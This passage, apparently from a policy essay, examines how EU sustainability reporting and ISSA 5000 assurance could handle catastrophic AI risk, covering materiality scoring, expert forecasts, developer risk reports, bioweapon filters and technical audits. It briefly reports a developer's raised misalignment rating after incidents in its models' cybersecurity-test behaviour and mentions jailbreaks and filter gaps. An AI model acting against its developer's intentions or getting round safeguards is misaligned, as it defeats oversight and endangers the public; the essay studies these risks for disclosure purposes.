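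Multiplying the scores makes this worse because they are only ranks. A likelihood score of 4 means "more likely than a 3", not "four times as likely as a 1". Harm B is 5,000 times as likely as Harm A, but its likelihood score is only 4 times as high. Harm A affects 100,000 times as many people as Harm B, but its severity score is less than twice as high. The scores understate both differences, but they understate the difference in severity far more.

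With a cut-off of 10, no harm in the lowest likelihood band can qualify, because the highest possible score there is 5 × 1 = 5. Even a risk of human extinction in that band would stay out of the report. The company has in effect set a minimum likelihood for reporting, perhaps without realizing it. If the second band starts at 1% a year, Harm A becomes reportable only when its yearly chance reaches 1%, when its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year.

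Companies have to consider the long term as well as the coming year. But even over ten years, Harm A has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, which would still get a likelihood score of 1 on most five-point scales.

Better scales would solve the problem. Suppose each extra point means ten times as many people or ten times the likelihood, and the company adds the points:

- Harm A: 6 points for a million people, minus 4 for a chance of 1 in 10,000, gives 2
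- Harm B: 1 point for ten people, minus 0.3 for a chance of 1 in 2, gives 0.7

Harm A now scores higher. A total of 2 stands for 10², or 100 people a year, and a total of 0.7 stands for about 5, so the totals match the expected tolls. This works because adding exponents is the same as multiplying the original numbers. The method also requires a severity scale with no upper limit, so a five-point scale won't work.

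Crude five-point scores give a company with 200 impacts a quick way to sort them, and they work tolerably well when the harms are of roughly similar size. They also avoid false precision, since a company may have little idea whether an extreme event has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. But they are a bad method for a company that might cause either twelve deaths or a million, because they cannot distinguish between the two.

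### The same harms with severity first

If Harm A is a human rights impact, the company has to give severity precedence over likelihood. It could do this in several ways, which would lead to different results.

The mildest option is to give severity extra weight. If the company squares the severity score before multiplying it by likelihood, Harm A gets 25 (5 × 5 × 1) and Harm B gets 36 (3 × 3 × 4). The robots still rank above the catastrophe, so it's hard to say that severity has taken precedence.

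The strictest reading of the human rights exception ignores likelihood and applies a cut-off to severity alone. With a severity cut-off of 4, the company reports Harm A and leaves out Harm B. That is a poor result for the ten warehouse workers who have an even chance of serious injury within the year. Paragraph 40 keeps likelihood as part of the test for potential harms, and nothing in it suggests that the exception should let companies leave out probable injuries.

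A third way is to report every human rights impact with a severity score of 5 and apply the usual cut-off to everything else. Both harms then appear in the report. This fits the United Nations' explanation best, because a low likelihood no longer offsets a very high severity, while a high likelihood can still make a less severe harm reportable. It also gives the same result as colouring the corner square red on EFRAG's grid.

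The third way has a different flaw. It ignores likelihood for the gravest harms, so it would include Harm A whether the chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion.

### A comparison with industrial accidents

Some safety regulators have put numbers on how much risk they will accept of rare accidents with many victims. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that, for major industrial sites, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based the figure on the risks that people had been prepared to tolerate around the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

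Read literally, this criterion does not rule out Harm A, because 1 in 10,000 is a lower chance than 1 in 5,000. But a limit chosen for 50 deaths should presumably be stricter for a million. The simplest assumption is that the limit falls in proportion, so that twice as many deaths means half the permitted chance. The British regulator did not extend its criterion this far, so the assumption is a substantial one. It gives:

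- 50 deaths: 1 in 5,000 a year
- 1,000 deaths: 1 in 100,000 a year
- 1 million deaths: 1 in 100 million a year

Harm A is 10,000 times as likely as the last of these limits allows. Even if the extension were too strict by a factor of a thousand, Harm A would still be ten times the limit. This limit is also for what a regulator should tolerate. One would expect a company to mention a danger in its annual report well before it became intolerable, so a limit for disclosure ought to be lower still.

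Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. A Dutch guideline for chemical sites allowed a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident killing ten people but only 1 in 10 million for one killing a hundred, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times less likely. Extended to a million deaths, the same rule would allow a chance of 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. Nobody could show that an AI system met that limit, which suggests that such limits stop being useful at some point as the number of deaths rises.

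Another of the Health and Safety Executive's figures leads to the opposite conclusion about Harm A. The Executive regards a risk of death below 1 in a million a year for any one person as broadly acceptable. If the victims could be anyone among the world's 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying in Harm A is about 1 in 80 million a year, which is well below that limit and smaller than everyday risks such as crossing the road.

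Regulators use a separate criterion for large accidents because a million deaths at once would do damage that measures of individual risk don't capture. Hospitals would fail, and a country might take generations to recover. Impact materiality is closer to this criterion than to one for individual risk, since scope depends on how many people are harmed.

### Why likelihood needs a floor

A company that multiplies five-point scores sets its minimum likelihood far too high for catastrophes, but having no minimum would be just as bad. If severity alone decided what companies must report, a chemistry textbook publisher would have to report that a reader might go on to make a nerve agent, an electricity company that it might supply the laboratory where a virus escapes, and a dairy that a new strain of flu might first infect a human there. Each of these events is possible and could kill a great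 many people.

Readers would soon skip those pages. They also could not distinguish the textbook publisher from a developer whose testers had found that its model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen. A rule that made every imaginable disaster material would defeat the ban on immaterial information, which exists to prevent reports like these.

Comparing expected deaths does not solve the problem, because one can always offset a lower likelihood by imagining a worse disaster. The proportional version of the British limit is one expected death per century. Human extinction would exceed that limit at a yearly chance of just over 1 in 800 billion, and no company could tell whether its own risk was above or below that level.

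A fixed minimum probability would be simple, but it would exclude some of the most severe risks. If the standard told companies to disregard anything below 1 in a million a year, it would keep Harm A and drop most of the far-fetched scenarios. It would also drop a 1 in 2 million annual chance of human extinction, which has an expected toll of 4,000 deaths a year, 40 times that of Harm A. And a developer whose experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million could avoid disclosure by choosing one below the minimum.

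The alternative is to require a minimum level of evidence, and ESRS 1 already contains a partial version of this requirement. Under paragraph 32, companies assess materiality using "reasonable and supportable information" that they can obtain without undue cost or effort. A developer could first ask whether evidence supports a particular route to the harm, and only then how likely that route is. Test results showing that a model gives real help with a pathogen would meet the minimum, but the textbook publisher's worry would not, because it rests only on the fact that chemistry can be dangerous.

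An evidence-based threshold seems better than a fixed number, because people can often agree that a danger is real long before they agree on its probability. Its weakness is that a company that doesn't look for evidence will have less of it. EFRAG does not require an exhaustive search. It lists the experience of similar companies, scientific data and expert advice among the usual sources, but says only that companies may consider them. A developer that ran no tests could still learn from a rival's published results, but it isn't required to consult them. A careful developer could therefore report a danger that a careless competitor, selling a very similar model, leaves out for lack of information.

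## Where a likelihood figure would come from

A threshold based on evidence works only if developers have evidence. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a developer would have to rely on expert surveys, public remarks by people in the industry, laboratory tests, reports of smaller accidents, and companies' risk reports on their own models. These sources measure different things, and many concern AI as a whole rather than a single company.

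### What ESRS 1 accepts as evidence

ESRS 1 does not require a numerical probability. EFRAG accepts qualitative analysis as part of the "reasonable and supportable information" that paragraph 32 requires. A developer could write that catastrophic misuse of its model is unlikely but plausible and give its reasons, without stating a percentage.

The rules are stricter about what a company may ignore. The list of usual sources that goes with paragraph 32 is optional, but paragraph 93 requires the company to use all reasonable and supportable information available to it without undue cost or effort. EFRAG expects this to include what the company already knows from managing its risks and setting its strategy, along with scientific research and its peers' experience. So a developer that ran no tests could not easily ignore a rival's published results for a very similar model, though it still would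 not have to run its own.

Whether a cost is undue depends on the company's size and resources, and on how much readers would gain. A company that spends billions of dollars on training models could hardly claim that paying for a few expert interviews is an undue cost. EFRAG also counts forecasts of future conditions as information, and the assessment covers the long term, meaning beyond five years. So a developer cannot dismiss a survey merely because it is about 2050.

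### Surveys, panels and insiders

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an early attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' figures were 2.1% and 0.38%, as Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports. Their short-term record is some reason to trust the superforecasters, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

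In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A panel not selected for disagreement would probably show a smaller gap.

The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), conducted in May and June 2026. The institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered once for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and once for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

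Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study's 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025.

Some people inside the companies have given high estimates. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, known as alignment science. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a figure of 25% on stage in September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his range as 10% to 25%.

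| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 5% and 10% |
| 2026 panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
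| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a comparable scale | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21% from weapons and cyberattacks |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

(The panel figures are for the median expert.)

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experts were asked. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, whereas the 2026 panel gave at most 1% for the same year. But the panel was asked about an outcome with about 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues also counted a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. The 21% is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the panel's figures are medians.

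Saeri and colleagues describe their results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page for the study, adds that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This point is fair about the industry, but a developer could not cite the 21% as the chance of mass death.

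None of these surveys gives a separate estimate of the chance of a million deaths, the harm in the earlier examples, but the panel's two questions set limits on it. An event that kills 800 million people also kills a million, and an event that kills a million also kills 50. If the forecasters were consistent, their figure for a million deaths by 2050 should lie between 1% and 62%. That range is very wide, but even 1% is high for a harm of this size.

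The insiders' figures are harder to use. Amodei gave neither a date nor a clear outcome. Hubinger gave both, but the estimate covers the whole industry and depends on future systems. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger considers existing models a "low" risk.

Even so, a company could not ignore such remarks. Its leaders' beliefs about the danger presumably affect its strategy, and EFRAG expects companies to use the information behind their strategy in their assessments. It would look odd if a chief executive spoke publicly of a 25% chance of disaster while the sustainability team recorded the likelihood as negligible. If the company's strategy is to build much more capable systems, the long-term part of its assessment should cover those systems too.

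### Tests, incidents and risk reports

Developers can use capability tests to learn what their own models can do. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

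This is good evidence that a route to mass harm exists, but it does not give a likelihood. For an attack to succeed, someone has to want to carry it out, choose this model, get past its safeguards, make the weapon, and release it where it will kill many people. The test mainly concerns the fourth step. If a developer could estimate each of the five steps only to within a factor of three, its estimate of the overall likelihood could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in either direction.

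Incident records are less useful here than in aviation, where millions of flights give a reliable accident rate. Suppose capable models have been in use for three years without a catastrophe. Even if the chance of one were 63% a year, three years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5% statistical standard, the record rules out only annual chances above 63%. Ruling out an annual chance above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

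Smaller incidents, in which nobody dies, can still change a careful estimate of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Developers' risk reports bring this evidence together, and some AI safety laws now require them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it expected to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses verbal ratings to make its argument, for example rating severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". In another report, Anthropic called the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models".

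ESRS 1 permits wording like this, but "very low" might mean 1 in 1,000 to one reader and 1 in a million to another. For an event that would kill a million people, expected deaths would be 1,000 under the first reading and one under the second.

Outside experts may also find the reasoning inadequate. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. The risk could still be very low, but a sustainability team would need more than the company's rating to justify leaving it out of its report.

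### From a worldwide figure to one company

A company reports only the impacts connected with it, so a developer that starts from a worldwide estimate has to work out how much of that risk is connected with its own models. This step is usually missing from public discussion.

Market share is a poor guide to each company's share of the risk. An attacker would probably look for the most capable model, or the one with the weakest safeguards, even if few ordinary customers used it. Loss of control may be most likely at whichever developer has the most advanced system, whether or not that system is on sale. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned the highest responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments and regulators, but they rated developers as a group, so their ratings cannot be used to divide the risk among companies. They also rated competition between developers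 as a separate risk, which cannot be attributed to any single company.

The next table uses two invented shares, 1% and 30%. It spreads each estimate evenly over its period, which is a simplification because the risk will probably change as AI improves.

| Worldwide estimate | Average chance per year | Company with a 1% share | Company with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the smaller project: 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 200,000 |
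| 2026 panel, slow progress: 1% by 2050 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress: 5% by 2050 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Hubinger: 10% within ten years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300 |

The highest company figure is about 20,000 times the lowest. The outcomes differ from row to row, but all are much worse than a million deaths, so the same forecasters would presumably give higher figures for an event that kills a million people.

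Whether the range matters depends on the threshold. If a company's lowest likelihood band covers everything below 1% a year, every company figure in the table gets the same bottom score. If the company uses the British industrial limit, extended to 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths, it reports the risk in every case. But with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, whether it reports the risk depends on whose forecast it uses and how large a share of the risk it assigns to itself. A developer that preferred not to disclose could choose the sceptics' estimate and defend the choice.

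A developer might also argue that its share is almost zero because an attacker who could not use its model would use another. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other developers exist.

Both figures are useful, but the marginal one should not decide materiality. If five companies sell equally capable models and an attacker needs only one, removing any one model would change very little. Each company could therefore report a marginal risk near zero while the danger from all five stayed the same. Under ESRS 1, a company that buys cobalt mined by children is still connected to the child labour even if somebody else would have bought the cobalt. A fairer baseline is what the attacker could do with textbooks and a search engine but no AI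 model.

### When a developer says its safeguards work

Many developers would accept that their models could be dangerous without safeguards, but say that the safeguards make a catastrophe remote. Paragraph 43(b) requires that a safeguard already be running and reasonably assumed to work, and developers have to meet this test for each route to the harm.

Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, that are meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they did not run on chats with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. The danger may have been small, since the contractors were presumably fewer than the general public and better known to the company. But a developer in that position could not have counted the filters as a safeguard when estimating the risk from those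 chats.

Small gaps in a filter's coverage can greatly increase the chance of an attack. The hypothetical filter in the previous section reduced the yearly chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If 1% of dangerous use bypassed that filter, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000. If 10% bypassed it, the chance would be about 1 in 900, because the unfiltered use alone would contribute 1 in 1,000.

A developer may also have to estimate the likelihood separately for different groups of customers. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users access to Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. The vetting is also a safeguard, and testing Fable's filters provides little evidence of whether it works. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5.1, but the strength of that evidence depends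 on how hard people tried to find one.

Saeri and colleagues' experts expected much less from safeguards in general. They thought that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would reduce the 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks to 12%. A company following paragraph 43(b) should start from 21%, because the 12% figure assumes measures that nobody has yet put in place. The experts were judging the whole industry, including its weakest safeguards, so a careful developer might do better. But if it claims its own safeguards reduce the risk a hundredfold, it should explain why they work so much better than the experts expected.

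Even good safeguards do not settle whether a company should report a risk, because paragraph 43(c) recognises that readers may want the information anyway. Without the word "may", companies would have to report every well-controlled danger.

One sensible way to apply the paragraph is to consider what would happen if the safeguards failed. If the model could give meaningful help with a weapon without its filters, public safety depends partly on those filters, and readers have good reason to want to know how well they work. The developer should then report the danger and its safeguards, even if it believes the remaining risk is very small. If the model could not give such help even without filters, readers lose little by not hearing about them.

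### Whether such weak numbers are worth reporting

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. According to Axios, he also told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". One could reasonably conclude that guesses do not belong in a company report, where a percentage looks like a measurement.

Readers may also misunderstand the numbers. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Some critics also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations, and a likelihood figure in a sustainability report could serve to advertise how powerful a product is.

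These are good reasons not to publish a percentage on its own, but weaker reasons to say nothing about the risk. A developer that leaves the risk out as too unlikely to matter has still estimated its likelihood, without showing readers how.

EFRAG accepts that a highly uncertain estimate can be useful, provided the company explains its main assumptions. Paragraph 88 requires companies to disclose significant uncertainties and the judgements that most affect what they report. When deciding whether information about a possible future event is material, they must also consider the range of outcomes and the likelihood of each.

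A company that had done no work could write "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million", so a range is useful only if the company also states the outcome and the period, whether the range covers one company or the whole industry, and which safeguards it takes into account. The company also has to give a reason for each end. A developer might explain that it got its low figure by assuming that its filters stop nearly every attempt, and its high figure by assuming that a determined attacker can get around them. Readers would then know what to look for in the next round of tests. A developer that could not defend even a range could still describe the danger in words and publish the test results behind its judgement.

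## What an auditor can and cannot confirm

When a developer publishes a range for its catastrophic risk, or leaves the risk out of its report, it makes many choices that readers cannot see. EU law therefore requires an independent auditor to check each sustainability report, which accountants call assurance.

The main international standard for sustainability assurance is ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued in November 2024. It works with any suitable reporting rules, including the ESRS, according to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition, *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), contains the full text.

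### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that a report is "fairly presented, in all material respects". With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the report is materially wrong, as in the model wording of the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025).

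Suppose a company reports how much water its factories used. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask managers how they collect the figures and check whether water use rose and fell with production. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also visit more of the factories, compare the figures with meter readings and invoices, and test whether staff follow the company's procedures.

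A limited assurance report must tell readers that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in reasonable assurance. The assurance must still increase their confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". An auditor who finds a sign of a material error, such as a source of emissions missing from the company's report, must keep investigating until it is clear whether the company's report is wrong.

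### The EU's rules after Omnibus I

The EU originally planned to start with limited assurance and perhaps move to reasonable assurance later. The European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if a study found this feasible. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as the Omnibus I Directive, removed that requirement to avoid raising companies' costs.

Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) confirms that limited assurance remains mandatory. The Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt an EU standard for it, nine months later than first planned. Until then, companies and auditors can use guidelines that the EU's committee of national audit regulators issued in September 2024, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*.

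The EU standard will probably be close to ISSA 5000. According to Accountancy Europe's *Sustainability update* (2026), the Commission asked the same committee to advise by 30 September 2026 on what to add to ISSA 5000 and what to remove. Possible additions include guidance on double materiality. ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first such period is 2027, when the revised ESRS become compulsory.

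Non-EU groups that report under Article 40a need an assurance opinion too. If the parent does not provide one, its EU subsidiary or branch must state this publicly.

Companies that reported in the first years of the CSRD complained about their auditors. The European Union acknowledged these concerns in the Omnibus directive and partly blamed the lack of a common assurance standard. It also wanted the revised ESRS to reduce the risk that auditors "inadvertently encourage" companies to report unnecessary information or spend too much on materiality assessments. The complaints suggest that auditors were asking for a lot, which is mildly reassuring to anyone worried about omissions. But the EU's response gives auditors a reason to ask for less, and questions about very unlikely catastrophes would be easy to drop.

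### How an auditor examines a materiality assessment

Under ISSA 5000, an auditor must understand how a company decides what to report and must evaluate whether its systems support a proper report. The auditor may consider whether the company identified its readers and their needs, chose suitable criteria, applied them correctly and selected the material information.

Auditors can normally presume that criteria set by law, such as the ESRS, are suitable. But EFRAG lets companies choose their own thresholds, and ISSA 5000 expects a company's own criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A scoring system would be hard to defend as complete if very unlikely harms could never reach the threshold, however many people they would kill.

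The standard also warns that managers' judgement creates a risk of bias, which may be lower where the reporting rules specify in detail what to disclose. Catastrophic AI risk has no topical standard, let alone detailed rules like those for carbon emissions, so an auditor should expect a greater risk of bias in disclosures about it.

Much of the evidence is in the company's files, such as scoring sheets, meeting minutes and notes of whom the company consulted. Because the revised ESRS let companies rule out whole topics without scoring each impact, IBR-IRE expects auditors to concentrate on why topics were ruled out and to check whether the company looked more closely at less obvious ones. EY's *EU Sustainability Developments* (2026) notes that companies still need evidence for their conclusions under the simpler approach.

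Auditors have to consider evidence that contradicts the sustainability report as well as evidence that supports it. They must also check the rest of the document that contains the report, usually the annual report, for material inconsistencies. A system card on a developer's website is not part of that document, but an auditor who reads the card and finds that it contradicts the sustainability report would have to resolve the conflict.

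Under ISSA 5000, omitting information that a company should have disclosed counts as a misstatement. The standard's example is a mining company that describes how it restored the land at three sites but doesn't mention two badly degraded ones. The auditor asks the company to correct the omission. If the company refuses and the omission is material, the auditor must give either a qualified conclusion, meaning that the report is sound except for a stated problem, or an adverse one, meaning that the report as a whole is wrong. The auditor must describe the problem in either case, so if the company had omitted a catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to tell readers about it.

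### A developer that leaves the risk out

The developer in the earlier examples does not disclose a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a million deaths because the risk scores 5 (5 for severity times 1 for likelihood) and the cut-off is 10. An auditor could ask three questions about this decision.

| Question | Main evidence | Can an auditor confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow a proper process? | Files, interviews, the company's criteria | Yes |
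| Was its judgement reasonable? | Contrary evidence, alternatives the company rejected | Partly, by identifying poor reasoning |
| Is 1 in 10,000 the right probability? | Forecasts and tests, but no past catastrophes | No |

The company's process for identifying risks is the easiest part for an auditor to check. Under ISSA 5000, if a company misses a risk that the auditor would have expected it to find, that may be a sign of an inadequate process. Suppose a developer employs people to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, but its sustainability team never assessed that risk. An auditor who knows about the testing could reasonably ask why nobody told the sustainability team.

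The auditor can also challenge the scoring. If mass death is a human rights impact, ESRS 1 requires severity to take precedence over likelihood, and multiplying 5 by 1 does not do that. This is probably the auditor's most useful challenge, because it concerns a mistake in applying the rules and does not require the auditor to understand AI or judge whether 1 in 10,000 is correct.

An auditor can also check safeguards, since a developer can count a filter only if it is already running. An auditor who tests a safeguard under ISSA 5000 looks at how the company applied it during the year, how consistently, and who or what applied it. Such a test should reveal a gap like the one in Anthropic's filtering of its contractors' chats. With limited assurance, however, the auditor may rely mainly on asking staff, who could say only that the company has filters.

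The auditor will find it harder to object if the developer corrects all these faults. The developer might put severity first, consult outside experts, record their views, and still conclude that the evidence is too speculative to make the risk material. The auditor can treat an unreasonable judgement as a misstatement, but cannot reject a reasonable one merely because another company might have decided differently. EFRAG's guidance gives the developer considerable discretion in judging very unlikely impacts.

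A series of reasonable choices can produce a biased result. A developer might use the sceptics' forecast, assign itself 1% of the worldwide risk and estimate a chance of 1 in 6 million a year. It could defend each choice separately, but both lower the estimate. ISSA 5000 directs auditors to consider whether managers' judgements indicate bias "even if they are individually reasonable". An auditor could ask the developer to show how less favourable assumptions would affect its conclusion.

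Managers also have to state in writing whether they believe the significant assumptions behind their estimates are appropriate, and confirm that they have given the auditor all relevant information. The auditor must compare these statements with other evidence. A chief executive who had publicly given a high figure for the risk might hesitate to sign off on a negligible one, or would at least have to explain the difference.

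An auditor cannot confirm any of this without seeing the evidence. A US parent company might refuse to share its dangerous-capability test results with the auditor. If the auditor could not get enough evidence another way, ISSA 5000 would require it to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement where the law allows.

### Why nobody can confirm the probability

Under limited assurance, an auditor reviewing an estimate about the future must evaluate whether the company applied the reporting rules properly and used an appropriate method consistently. The auditor then considers whether further checks are needed, but does not automatically have to test the assumptions or the data.

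With reasonable assurance, the auditor has to do at least one of the following:

- test the company's method, assumptions and data
- make an independent estimate, either a single figure or a range
- look at what happened between the estimate and the date of the auditor's report

An auditor can check a forecast such as next year's electricity use against past bills and the first few months' consumption. This kind of check works badly for the probability of a catastrophe, because a year without one is almost equally likely whether the annual chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

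An independent estimate would not help much either. The forecasts and market shares in the previous section gave yearly chances for a single company ranging from 1 in 300 to 1 in 6 million. An auditor who treated all of these as reasonable would have to accept almost any figure the developer chose.

When the EU dropped reasonable assurance, it lost the prospect of auditors testing the assumptions behind the probability estimate more thoroughly. That testing would have been useful, though it could not have confirmed the probability itself. For example, a developer might assume that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor could test that claim, but limited assurance does not normally require it.

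ISSA 5000 recognises that forward-looking information becomes more speculative as the period it covers gets longer. Auditors do not have to establish whether a company will achieve its targets or carry out its strategy. XRB, New Zealand's standard setter for company reporting, notes that the IAASB added wording clarifying that auditors do not assure the outcome of forward-looking information.

### Help from outside experts

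Few auditors could judge whether a model gives meaningful help with a pathogen. ISSA 5000 requires the audit team and any outside experts to have enough competence between them, so an auditor could bring in a biosecurity specialist or somebody who tests AI models.

The auditor has to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, including any interests or relationships that might affect the expert's independence. The auditor also needs to understand the field well enough to set the scope of the expert's work and judge whether the findings are reasonable. This includes evaluating any important assumptions or data the findings depend on.

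Under these rules, an auditor cannot simply attach an expert's opinion to the file, because the auditor remains responsible for the conclusion. The objectivity requirement could be hard to meet for frontier AI, because few people can test the most capable models, and many of them have probably worked for a developer, received funding from one or hope to work for one. A past job need not disqualify an expert, but the auditor would have to ask about it.

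Experts could also help when a developer has good reason to keep information secret, such as the steps by which its model helped a tester make a toxin. The European Union allows companies to omit trade secrets, classified information and details that could harm people's security, but makes these omissions subject to assurance. IBR-IRE explains that a company must disclose that it has used an exemption and reconsider it at each reporting date, and that the auditor's file must contain the grounds for it. An auditor with a suitable expert could read the full test results and confirm that the developer had withheld details because they were dangerous, not merely embarrassing.

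### Technical audits of frontier developers

Technical audits, in which specialists examine a developer's models and safeguards directly, could provide some of the evidence that a sustainability auditor lacks. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was a limited version of this. It examined whether Anthropic's judgement was well supported, which is the question an ordinary auditor most needs help with.

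A fuller audit would test some of the assumptions. Suppose the auditors send a model 300 dangerous requests and its filters block them all. If the requests are a fair sample of what attackers would send, the auditors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests get through (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 get through would take about 30,000 requests, which automated testing makes feasible. The weak point is the sample, because a determined attacker may think of something the auditors did not.

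Such tests would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. If an audit settled the estimates for two of the five steps in the earlier example of an attack, such as how often attackers get past the filters and how much the model then helps them, the possible error would fall from a factor of 243 to a factor of 3³, or 27. A technical audit could not determine how many people want to carry out an attack.

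The auditors would need a good deal of access. To measure what a model can do without its safeguards, they would need a version with the filters turned off. To check that the filters ran all year, they would need the company's logs. To assess the risk of loss of control, they would have to examine models before release and the security of the computers that run them. A developer might reasonably worry about leaks, so the auditors would also need strong security.

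Outdated evidence would also be a problem. ISSA 5000 lets an auditor use evidence from earlier years about a safeguard that has not changed, provided the auditor tests it again at least every third engagement. Frontier developers can release several models a year, so a technical audit from March may describe a model the company has replaced by December.

Independence is harder to secure than access. A technical auditor may depend on the developer for both payment and access to the model, and could lose them after a harsh report. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under a code of ethics and national regulators supervise them. Ball's 2025 framework for private governance offers one possible structure, in which private bodies certify developers under government oversight. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from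 lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The oversight should make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient certifier, but a voluntary scheme may not attract the developers that most need checking.

A sustainability auditor could use a technical audit as evidence under ISSA 5000, but would have to evaluate whether the people who did it were competent and their work adequate for the purpose. If the technical auditors had issued an assurance report for many companies to use, the sustainability auditor would also have to judge the standard they had followed. A common standard for technical audits would make that judgment much easier. It could also let the developer's customers rely on one audit, for example when a bank and a hospital use the same model.

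### False comfort and careless omission

Assurance could make readers too confident. *Managing uncertainty in sustainability disclosure*, from the global business association WBCSD, says auditors help ensure that companies' estimates and assumptions "can be relied upon". That is fair for estimates of a factory's water use but too generous for estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Even a perfect audit would confirm only that the company had reported properly, not that its model was safe.

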